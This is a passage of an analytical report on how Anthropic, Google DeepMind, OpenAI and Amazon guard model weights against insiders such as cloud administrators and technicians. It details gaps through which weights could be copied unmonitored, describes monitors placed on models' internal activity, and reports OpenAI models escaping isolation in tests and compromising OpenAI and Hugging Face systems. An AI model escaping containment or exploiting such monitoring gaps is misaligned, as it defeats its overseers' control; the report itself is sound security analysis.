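The bandwidth limits are the most promising of these against an administrator. They restrict how much data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic eventually wants them to be tight enough that it would detect a theft before the thief could finish, even if the attacker had already taken over much of its systems. In May 2025, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and gave no figure. It also didn't say whether hardware enforces them, as RAND's SL4 requires, or only software.

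Two-party approval requires an employee who needs the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's agreement, and the permission expires automatically. This is a good control on people who request access. But a hypervisor administrator who takes a snapshot of a running machine doesn't request access, and the report doesn't say whether the snapshot would need approval. Everyone who can use the approval system is by definition a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic built the control for people it excludes from the standard that the control serves.

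Code review could restrict Anthropic's platform engineers. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls. Staff would define all new production infrastructure in code, and the security team would review changes to it. An engineer who wanted to weaken a server's settings would then have to propose the change in a file that colleagues read. Review works only if nobody can make the change directly on the machine. Anthropic's to-do list in the 2025 report included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls could be bypassed at the time.

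The physical controls mostly protect places other than the data centres that hold the weights. The report's examples of physical attacks are breaking into offices and coercing employees, and its physical safeguards are for offices, guests and discarded media. It leaves the security of the data centres largely to the partners that run them. These partners must have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, approval for access to model deployments, and "insider threat protections". The last of these is the report's closest reference to a provider's hypervisor administrators or technicians.

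### Are a cloud provider's staff "insiders"?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. His case had four premises:

1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, which includes any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. These companies run Claude in their ordinary data centres, so their machines hold its weights.
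3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of them would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. It could also alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled.
4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka inferred from the many cloud regions offering Claude that the data centres were ordinary. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He was clear that the standard applies in the providers' data centres, but he didn't say which people there it is supposed to stop.

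One participant disputed the claim that a team could extract the weights, arguing that AWS's Nitro design gives no employee a login to the host and that being near a server is not the same as having access to its data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He added that Anthropic's own white paper on confidential inference described protections that data centres did not yet have. Nitro protects well against one dishonest operator but less well against Habryka's scenario, because AWS designs and updates Nitro, and an executive who ordered a theft might be able to involve the people who do that work.

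Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubted that the scenario was realistic. He didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak similarly argued that the crime could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. Habryka agreed that the scenario was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, but noted that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite enormous risks. His more important point was that the policy lists attackers by type without specifying how motivated they must be. He seems right about that, though it is better evidence that the protection falls short of the policy's wording than that a theft is likely.

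Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about what "insider" meant. Karnofsky said that the May 2025 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He took insiders to be people with authorised access, including those at partner companies, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. He was 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would agree with him.

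Karnofsky later narrowed his reading, saying he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the *weights*. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to systems that process the weights. He considered partner employees in scope if they can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

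Habryka's reading fits the policy better overall, though the documents give each side some support. In Habryka's favour, Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and its changelog justifies the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. The 2025 report also treats attacks on cloud providers as supply chain attacks. But the footnote defines "an insider" without mentioning an employer, and the report requires partners to have insider threat protections, which shows that Anthropic sometimes uses "insider" for other companies' staff.

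But his reading covers infrastructure staff less fully than it might appear to. Suppose a technician at a cloud provider, acting alone, steals weights because of a grudge or to sell them later. If "insider" means Anthropic's own staff, the list of attackers in scope does not include the technician, who is not an espionage team or a cybercrime group either. The table shows how coverage depends on the reading.

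| Reading of the footnote | Provider's hypervisor administrator, acting alone | Provider's technician, acting alone | Provider's espionage team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders are Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | Not listed | Not listed | In scope |
| Insiders include partner staff, and access to systems is enough (the literal wording) | Excluded | Excluded, if physical access counts | Excluded, if it works through such staff |
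| Only people authorised to access weights are excluded (Karnofsky's later reading) | In scope, unless authorised | In scope, unless authorised | In scope, unless it works through authorised staff |

### Fifty people or three thousand?

The participants also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers, partly because they were counting different groups. Habryka estimated it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included everyone at partner companies with access to the relevant systems. He and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100 when they read the policy. Karnofsky gave no total, but he thought more of these people worked inside Anthropic than outside it, and he doubted that thousands of partner employees had authorised access to weights.

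Habryka replied that authorisation was irrelevant, since a security standard is supposed to deal with people who break rules. He still thought that hundreds of people outside Anthropic might have both the opportunity and a motive, or perhaps only tens if few executives at partners had authorised access. Greenblatt had considered only Anthropic's own employees. He thought a high fraction of them might be excluded if the phrase covered everyone who can work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface.

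Even the 50 to 100 people Habryka had expected would exceed the 20 whom RAND's SL3 allows to copy weights. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a number or range for its own staff and for its partners.

The text excludes from its scope any Anthropic employee who administers servers that run Claude and any insider whom a state has recruited. Anthropic must also document how models in a partner's environment meet the standard. It doesn't have to publish that document, so outsiders can't see whether the company treated the partner's administrators as a threat.

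### Version 3 drops the list of attackers

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this part. He had also come to think that including so much specific detail was probably a bad idea, and version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, is closer to that view. Neither version 3.0 nor the current version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, specifies whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders. Version 3.4 has no list of attackers in and out of scope, and mentions sophisticated insiders only in the changelog entry for version 2.2.

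The exclusion is therefore no longer a formal rule, but it continues in practice. Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which it designed for a standard that left these insiders out. The new text doesn't extend those protections to cover the people excluded in 2025. Anthropic may have done so voluntarily, but readers can't hold it to that.

Version 3 also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for every developer. Anthropic (2026) explained when announcing the change that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". The policy refers to RAND's levels only in the recommendations.

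| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
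| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Records of all critical development work, analysed by AI; research into extreme security | Security roughly in line with SL4; protection even from insiders with the most access |

The recommendation on automated research has the broadest language on insiders in any version of the policy. Under it, developers should be able to argue that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls should restrict employees and contractors, up to the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. They should also cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and unauthorised changes to models. ASL-3 mostly ignored this kind of misuse and tampering because it was a standard against theft. "Other insiders" could include a provider's administrators,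 but the policy doesn't define the term.

Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations, but it makes two conditional commitments. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations. If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, again delaying if necessary. SL4 might then become something like a requirement for Anthropic. Neither commitment applies in an ordinary close race against less careful competitors.

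In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi approved of the policy's references to SL4 and to insiders as senior as the chief executive. But he called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic decides for itself whether an argument is strong and can change the text at any time. This criticism seems fair for infrastructure staff, because people could at least argue about whether Anthropic had complied with the old standard, even though its exclusion was badly worded.

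Two provisions may still matter for cloud providers. The executive responsible for the policy must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing the security measures for its models, and then either keep to those measures or report noteworthy changes. The February 2026 report lists notable controls in an appendix on model weight security. Anthropic is more firmly committed to the measures described there than to anything the policy itself says about infrastructure.

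The reasons for the 2025 exclusion have also weakened. They depended on what a thief could do with the models of the time, mainly help amateurs make weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that hacking by AI is not one of the four threats the policy covers, yet it led to more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security. One stolen copy of a model that is very good at hacking could do a lot of damage even if only a few people used it, so the argument that a handful of dishonest employees hardly affects the risk is much less convincing for such a model.

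### From rented clouds to its own data centres

In practice, Anthropic has done more about infrastructure than its policy requires. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The results include:

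- fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default
- more monitoring of the host machines themselves, to reveal unexpected behaviour as it happens

The first of these reduces the number of people with lasting access, who were half of the group excluded in 2025. The other half, who could request access, may have grown as a result. Blocking outgoing traffic by default makes a large theft harder, but how well this works against an administrator depends on who can change the setting. Host monitoring is the most direct response to infrastructure insiders that Anthropic has described publicly. It covers "our infrastructure", which may not include the layers beneath a rented virtual machine.

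Anthropic is increasingly responsible for those layers itself. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added goals for data centre physical security and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the policy requires. It attributed the change to the growth of its own data centres and of "bare-metal" deployments, in which a customer runs its software directly on a physical server without the provider's hypervisor. The goals are part of a wider list of security improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027, so it could meet that target without achieving these two.

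This shift should make it easier to tell who counts as an insider. Anthropic's own staff would normally administer its bare-metal servers, and the technicians in its own data centres would be its employees or contractors. Anthropic could vet and monitor them directly. But under the 2025 definition, the shift would also replace provider staff, whose status is uncertain, with insiders who have access to the relevant systems and are therefore clearly out of scope. The new goals would have to make up for that exclusion.

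Anthropic has also tried out much stricter arrangements. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it was instead pursuing two other projects, one of which was a small-scale simulation of work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, planned to run some models in isolation soon, and had begun putting some of the controls into production. It had not focused on the physical controls, which are the ones that would restrict technicians.

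The other project is a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. A prototype runs on Anthropic's production systems, and the company now signs all internal traffic to and from its models. An administrator who secretly replaced or altered the weights might therefore be caught, which makes this one of the few measures against tampering that any developer has published. It would do little against an administrator who started a private copy of the model and read the answers directly, because nobody would be checking those outputs.

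The monitoring goal, due on 1 January 2027, might help with that. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and plans to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The records could catch infrastructure staff only if they included snapshots, storage copies and console sessions as well as queries and code changes, and if the people who administer the logging machines could not edit them. In a rented data centre, some of those records belong to the provider. Anthropic set these goals before announcing in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model, so its plans may have changed.

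## What do Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to?

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI mentions hypervisor administrators or firmware engineers in its safety policies. Google promises to protect its more dangerous models against insiders but specifies almost none of the measures. OpenAI lists more measures, including physical security where its models are hosted, but it is unclear whether these cover people who work there for other companies. Google's promises apply to more of the relevant staff because it owns much of its infrastructure.

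### Google's thresholds

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. For each one, Google recommends a security level numbered after RAND's. The policy first appeared in May 2024. Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the latest in late July.

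| Threshold | What the model can do | Security level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | These attackers are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Cyber uplift | Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defences could limit the damage |
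| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would be slower, and society could defend itself |
| AI research acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially, as shown by actual use | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| AI research automation | Replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief could reach far greater capabilities quickly |

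Version 3.1 also added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google recommends no particular security level for these.

The security levels apply to models that Google is still developing, whereas many of its other safeguards apply only when it releases a model. This matters because infrastructure staff can often access a model's files long before its release.

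### What "2+" adds to SL2

Earlier versions recommended plain SL2 for the three misuse thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI. RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model. Google now uses SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind gives these examples of what the additional measures "may include":

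- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for "personnel with sensitive access"
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or confined environments, for processing untrusted inputs
- red-teaming, in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

Only the first two are specifically about insiders. They probably cover infrastructure staff, since an administrator who can copy a server's memory has sensitive access in the ordinary sense. But both work by identifying untrustworthy people, and neither would physically or technically stop someone the checks missed. RAND's SL3 includes dedicated machines, two-person approval and a cap on the number of people who can copy weights, while Google's examples for 2+ include nothing similar.

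Google mentions measures to "prevent unilateral access" only at level 3, in a footnote. This may be the framework's most useful phrase for covering infrastructure insiders. It concerns access of any kind, so it would apply to a storage administrator who can copy a volume without anyone else's help, even one without permission to open the model. But Google says only that level 3 "may include" such measures, and it recommends level 3 only for models that have already sped up AI progress substantially.

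The GovAI staff member welcomed level 2+ as "especially valuable" at a time when AI companies increasingly recognise insider threats. Google gave level 2+ less prominence. In April 2026, it added two short paragraphs about version 3.1 to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), its announcement of version 3.0. The added paragraphs describe the new thresholds and the risk management process but don't mention the change in security.

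### Goals without the checklist

Google aligns its levels with RAND's goals but says it is not adopting RAND's lists of concrete measures. For example, it doesn't promise to meet RAND's 21-day deadline for firmware updates or to keep append-only logs.

A company that seriously pursued RAND's SL3 goal of stopping insiders would have to go beyond RAND's list of security measures, which does little about a dishonest hypervisor administrator. But an outsider can check a list far more easily than a goal, and Google doesn't say how anyone would know that it had reached a goal.

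Google's reasoning about chemical and biological weapons also doesn't fit RAND's scale well. Google argues that the people a model would most help with such weapons are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3 attackers, but RAND includes insiders in OC3. The argument works if the thief also wants the weapon, but a bribed technician may want only the money. Greenblatt made a similar objection when Anthropic excluded insiders. Google presumably doesn't rely on the argument completely, since it adds measures against insiders at this threshold.

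### Tampering and unlogged use

Google promises more protection against tampering than RAND's levels require. Its security measures are meant to prevent the "unauthorized modification" of weights as well as their theft, because either could let someone remove a model's safeguards. Readers can't tell from a RAND level how Google would prevent modification. The review of training data is the only example for level 2+ that directly checks for tampering, and it wouldn't detect changes a storage administrator made to the weights after training.

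Google DeepMind's glossary defines security measures as protection against "unauthorized actors". A hypervisor administrator is authorised to run the machine but not to copy the model on it. The natural reading is that an administrator who copies the weights becomes an unauthorised actor, but Google doesn't say so explicitly, and the dispute over Anthropic's use of "insider" shows that ambiguity in such a term can matter a lot.

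Google discusses insiders who misuse a model separately from insiders who steal one. It judges that baseline controls, "such as background checks and access restrictions", already address insider misuse at its misuse thresholds, and that it needs nothing more for now. Access restrictions are a reasonable safeguard against a researcher who wants the model's help with something dangerous, but they do much less to stop an administrator who starts a second copy of the model on a server the restrictions don't cover. The background check may be the main remaining safeguard against that administrator.

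### "Adequate" security

Google doesn't have to apply the security level it recommends. It can accept a model's risk if it judges that the existing security is "adequate", for example because other models with similar capabilities have the same or weaker security. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

One argument for this flexibility is that protecting Google's model to a very high standard slows research and prevents little harm if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal. Google argues that its recommended security levels work only if the whole field applies them.

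If every developer reasoned this way, security would settle near the level of the weakest. Developers also publish so little about how they control infrastructure staff that their security is hard to compare on this point. Google could conclude that its security matched a competitor's without knowing whether the competitor's storage administrators could copy the weights on their own. The GovAI post criticises the framework more broadly for relying on Google's own judgement and for not explaining who could block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

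### When one company owns everything

Google develops models, designs AI chips, runs a cloud and operates data centres, so it could employ all three insiders who had separate employers in the earlier test of RAND's levels. It would still give some work to outsiders, such as on-site contractors and makers of other components, but far less than a developer that rents its servers would.

The policy's wording fits this arrangement, at least in the name it uses. According to the GovAI post, version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". A commitment about Google's personnel should therefore cover the cloud division's engineers as well as the people who train models.

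Owning its servers gives Google direct control over vetting and monitoring, and would make it easier to meet RAND's SL4 rule that no third party may enter the protected area. But it also removes a check, because inside one company the hypervisor team and the people who investigate it report to the same executives. A developer that rents servers can write security duties into its contract with the provider, and the provider keeps a separate set of logs.

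Google says its approach "embeds security into every layer" of its AI systems, from data and infrastructure to applications. This wording is too general to make Google's commitments more precise, and the only layer below the software that they mention is data centre security, at level 4. The table applies the four grades, and each level includes the ones before it.

| Google's level | Insiders as a threat | Host system and hypervisor | Firmware | Storage | Hardware and building |
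|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2+ | Named | Implied: "every layer", background checks | Implied: "every layer" | Implied: "every layer", background checks | Implied: "every layer", background checks |
| 3 | Named | Implied: hardened infrastructure, no unilateral access | Implied: hardened infrastructure | Implied: measures against exfiltration | Implied: hardened infrastructure |
| 4 | Named | Implied: isolated weights | Implied: further hardening | Implied: isolated weights | Named: "enhanced data center security" |

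Google's framework links to a public overview of the company's infrastructure security for background, but it doesn't make any control in that overview a condition for any capability threshold. Google could therefore change those controls without changing the framework.

In Private AI Compute, Google's service for sensitive user data, nobody can open a command line on the platform that runs its AI chips. A similar rule for every machine that holds a dangerous model would restrict administrators more than anything listed under level 2+, but the framework doesn't require one at any level.

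### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI divides its commitments between two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its main safety policy, and version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the latter on 28 May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

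OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI requires security controls for High models during development, so the controls should protect unreleased weights.

Neither document cites a RAND level. OpenAI refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001, SOC 2 and, in the Preparedness Framework, NIST's SP 800-53. These standards help companies run securely, but they don't show which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. The Preparedness Framework says its practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries", so it covers insiders, and it has no exclusion like the one Anthropic adopted a month later.

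OpenAI lists the controls in an appendix, which it introduces as illustrative. It commits more firmly in the security part, stating at the start that it "will require" the listed practices for High models. The table shows grades for these practices, with the three on auditing and oversight combined in the last row.

| OpenAI's control for High models | Host system and hypervisor | Firmware | Storage | Hardware and building |
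|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models, covering internal threats (three practices) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Layered defences | Implied: isolated workloads | Silent | Implied: encryption | Named: data centre security |
| Zero trust, with hardware-backed security | Implied: infrastructure | Implied | Implied | Silent |
| Least privilege and regular access reviews | Implied | Silent | Implied | Silent |
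| Multi-factor login, managed devices, access logs | Implied | Silent | Implied | Silent |
| Secure software development | Implied: critical components | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Multi-person approval of infrastructure changes | Implied | Implied | Implied | Silent |
| Reputable hardware and vetted suppliers | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named: hardware |
| Continuous monitoring of logs | Implied | Implied | Implied | Silent |
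| Patching of known flaws | Implied | Implied | Implied | Silent |
| Red-teaming | Implied: research and product systems | Silent | Implied | Silent |
| Outside audits and management oversight | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this appendix consists mostly of principles and themes, such as "Zero Trust" and "Principle of Least Privilege". That is true of much of it. Least privilege means giving people only the access their jobs require, but a storage administrator's job may require the ability to copy everything.

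OpenAI's commitment to multi-person approval is more concrete. It should stop one engineer from switching off logging on a server or installing altered firmware. But it only applies to changes to critical infrastructure, and an administrator who takes a snapshot or replicates a volume doesn't change the system that holds the weights. Whether these actions need a second person's approval depends on how OpenAI defines a change.

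The newer document partly closes this gap. OpenAI lists multi-party approval, detailed logging and multi-factor login among its controls on access to unreleased weights, so approval covers access to the weights as well as changes to the systems around them. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual internal activity, and restricts outgoing traffic by default when models run. As with Anthropic's approval system, it is unclear whether an administrator who copies memory from a lower layer of the system would trigger a request for approval.

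OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights "at rest and in transit", which covers disks and networks but leaves a similar gap for weights in the memory of a server running the model.

### Whose staff guard the rented buildings?

OpenAI rents computing from several providers, so other companies employ many of the people closest to its model weights. OpenAI's documents could cover these people in three ways, but none is certain.

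The Governance Framework says that access controls and inspections protect the "physical security of hosting infrastructure". Most of that infrastructure is in buildings that other companies run, so the commitment means little unless it covers those buildings too. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the inspections check the technicians as well as the doors and equipment. It also doesn't say who carries them out, so a provider might satisfy the wording by inspecting its own site.

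The screening rule covers "personnel (employees and contractors)". This clearly includes an engineer whom OpenAI hires through an agency. But a cloud provider's hypervisor administrator works for a supplier, and few people would call that person OpenAI's contractor. If "contractors" excludes cloud providers' employees, the rule leaves out most infrastructure staff in a rented cloud.

The third route is the Preparedness Framework's rule calling for "continuous vetting and monitoring" of suppliers. This covers the provider as a company, and a thorough review would presumably include how it controls its administrators. But the rule appears under the heading of *software* supply chains, next to a rule about code libraries, and OpenAI doesn't say that providers must match its own controls. Anthropic's 2025 report did require equivalent controls at its partners, including insider threat protections,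 and in this respect it covered rented infrastructure better than either of OpenAI's frameworks.

OpenAI may well have such terms in its contracts. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper from October 2026, also proposes that governments require companies that host and run AI models to secure the systems they control. Such a law would bind providers whatever their contracts said, but OpenAI doesn't promise the same result in its own policies in the meantime.

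### What became of the 2024 plans

OpenAI explained the problem of infrastructure insiders more clearly in 2024 than in its later frameworks. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* pointed out that weights have to be decrypted and loaded onto working machines before anyone can use them. If an attacker compromises the infrastructure that makes them available, "the model weights are liable to be stolen". OpenAI wrote that ordinary access controls and network monitoring help, but that maximum protection would need new approaches. One of its ideas was trusted computing on AI accelerators, the kind of hardware protection that can shut out a host's administrators.

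A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined the security architecture of the supercomputers on which the company trains models.

Neither framework includes a commitment to use trusted accelerators. The Preparedness Framework mentions "hardware-backed security" for reaching critical resources, which could mean as little as a physical key for logging in. The Governance Framework contains no commitment to protect weights in memory. OpenAI may have turned on such protection anyway, since NVIDIA's recent GPUs offer it.

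### Controls built for a dangerous model

OpenAI made its most detailed security statements in 2026, after its own models escaped their isolation during internal tests of hacking ability. The models, which were running with some safeguards reduced, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it hadn't told them to target Hugging Face.

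At about the same time, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's appendix describes only the High standard, so the Critical standard has to be defined elsewhere.

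OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company's first steps were to pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, keep its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and leave many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

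Several of the August measures would restrict human insiders too:

- **Fewer standing privileges.** OpenAI is reducing the number of permanent powerful permissions in its research environment. Of everything it has published, this bears most directly on platform engineers and administrators.
- **Network isolation.** OpenAI designed its new controls so that one compromised job or supporting service can't reach the internet without authorisation. A single administrator who controlled one of those services might be stuck as well, unless the same person could also change the network rules.
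- **Better logs.** OpenAI is improving how it collects and watches security logs, but doesn't say whether administrators can edit them.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists "stronger protection of model weights" among the requirements for work on Astra. This phrase could refer to anything from more encryption to guarded rooms.

Most of the new monitoring targets the model. Detectors inspect its internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It might also catch a person who used the model to steal data through a monitored system, but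 an administrator who started a private copy of the model could run it without the detectors.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026), similarly emphasizes the model. Its first safety point about the launch is that OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by Astra.

On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model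 safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

An offline training environment is an obstacle for an infrastructure insider because it removes the easiest way to send a terabyte of weights out of the building, but how much it helps depends on who can reconnect it. The automatic stop is less relevant because it responds to a model reaching the internet, so a technician who carries out a drive would not trigger it.

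### Does ownership help on paper?

The table compares the two companies' published frameworks, using the strongest wording that either applies to each question.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders as a threat | Named, from level 2+ | Named |
| Host system and hypervisor | Implied | Implied |
| Firmware | Implied | Implied |
| Storage | Implied | Named: encryption at rest |
| Hardware and building | Named at level 4 only | Named: data centre security, inspections |
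| Tampering with weights | Named | Implied: "integrity" of critical assets |
| RAND level | 2+, 3 or 4 | None |
| Who employs infrastructure staff | Mostly Google | Often a provider |
| If a rival's security is weaker | May match it | Must stay more protective and say so publicly |

The last row refers to OpenAI's rule for what it may do if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change. Google's "adequate" clause has no such conditions.

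Google owns its infrastructure, so its general phrase "personnel with sensitive access" can, on paper, include nearly everyone who touches the machines. OpenAI, which rents, names more of the infrastructure layers in its documents but may leave out many of the people who work on them.

The difference matters less for a storage administrator acting alone at either company. Google's written commitments for a level 2+ model suggest that the administrator would face a background check and an insider risk team. OpenAI's suggest encrypted disks and a second person's approval, if the administrator works for OpenAI and copying a volume counts as access to the weights. Neither company publicly commits to a barrier, such as RAND's hardware limit on outgoing data, that would hold even if the administrator ignored the rules.

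## What do the other developers' policies say about these layers?

Amazon's safety policy describes the hypervisors, storage and data centres beneath its models in more detail than the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI do. But most of that detail covers Amazon's current systems, and little of it is a commitment. Microsoft, which also runs a large cloud, promises to protect its more dangerous models against insiders but doesn't mention its data centre staff. Meta, xAI and NVIDIA commit to little more than restricting access to the weights.

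### Amazon describes its own cloud

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has no date or version number. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trace it to the Paris AI summit of February 2025 in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They were still applying it to a new model in January 2026.

Amazon's framework sets three thresholds. A model crosses one if it could help a non-expert make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new software flaws, or fully automate AI research. Amazon will then apply security measures against "unauthorized access to model weights or guardrails", and will not release the model until its safeguards are adequate. The framework doesn't specify which attackers the measures should stop, and it cites no RAND level.

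Three of the framework's eight pages describe Amazon's existing security. The AI servers in its cloud use Nitro, the design that gives no employee a login to the host. Amazon says "no human access is possible" to the Nitro components or the main circuit board, presumably meaning that no one can log in, since technicians still repair the hardware. Operators also have no access to the service that holds Amazon's encryption keys.

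The people who build and run the data centres "do not have logical access to the software layers" above them. This is the most direct statement about technicians in any of these developers' policies. The restriction matters because some attacks, such as TEE.fail, need both physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Anyone who doesn't work in the building every day has to apply for temporary access for a specific task. Amazon records entries on video, keeps access records for at least ten years, and compares them with its software logs when it sees a need. An investigator could match a technician's visit with what happened on a server at the time.

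Amazon also encrypts model data and the checkpoints it saves during training, so a storage administrator who copied a checkpoint would need the key to read it. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't protect such checkpoints well enough.

It covers firmware less directly. Amazon designs many of its own components, and two people must approve "all code check-ins". If this includes firmware, an Amazon engineer could not add malicious code alone. The rule doesn't apply to engineers at the companies that make the GPUs Amazon buys. Amazon vets its component suppliers. It also ships finished racks to central warehouses before sending them to a region, so someone who tampers with a rack would find it harder to choose where it ends up.

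Administrators of the cloud accounts in which Amazon develops its models may be the insiders with the most power left. Nitro shuts out the cloud's operators, but not an account administrator who can change the policy on a key. Amazon requires hardware login tokens and membership in an approved group for access to model data, and applies two-person rules to "more sensitive operations". It doesn't say whether those operations include changing a key policy or copying a storage volume. Its examples of what it monitors for insider threats are code repositories, wiki pages and design documents.

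Amazon says that Nitro provides "confidential computing properties". A host with no operator access isn't by itself an attested trusted execution environment, so the phrase doesn't show that Amazon meets RAND's conditions for SL4.

### Microsoft's "full-stack" promise

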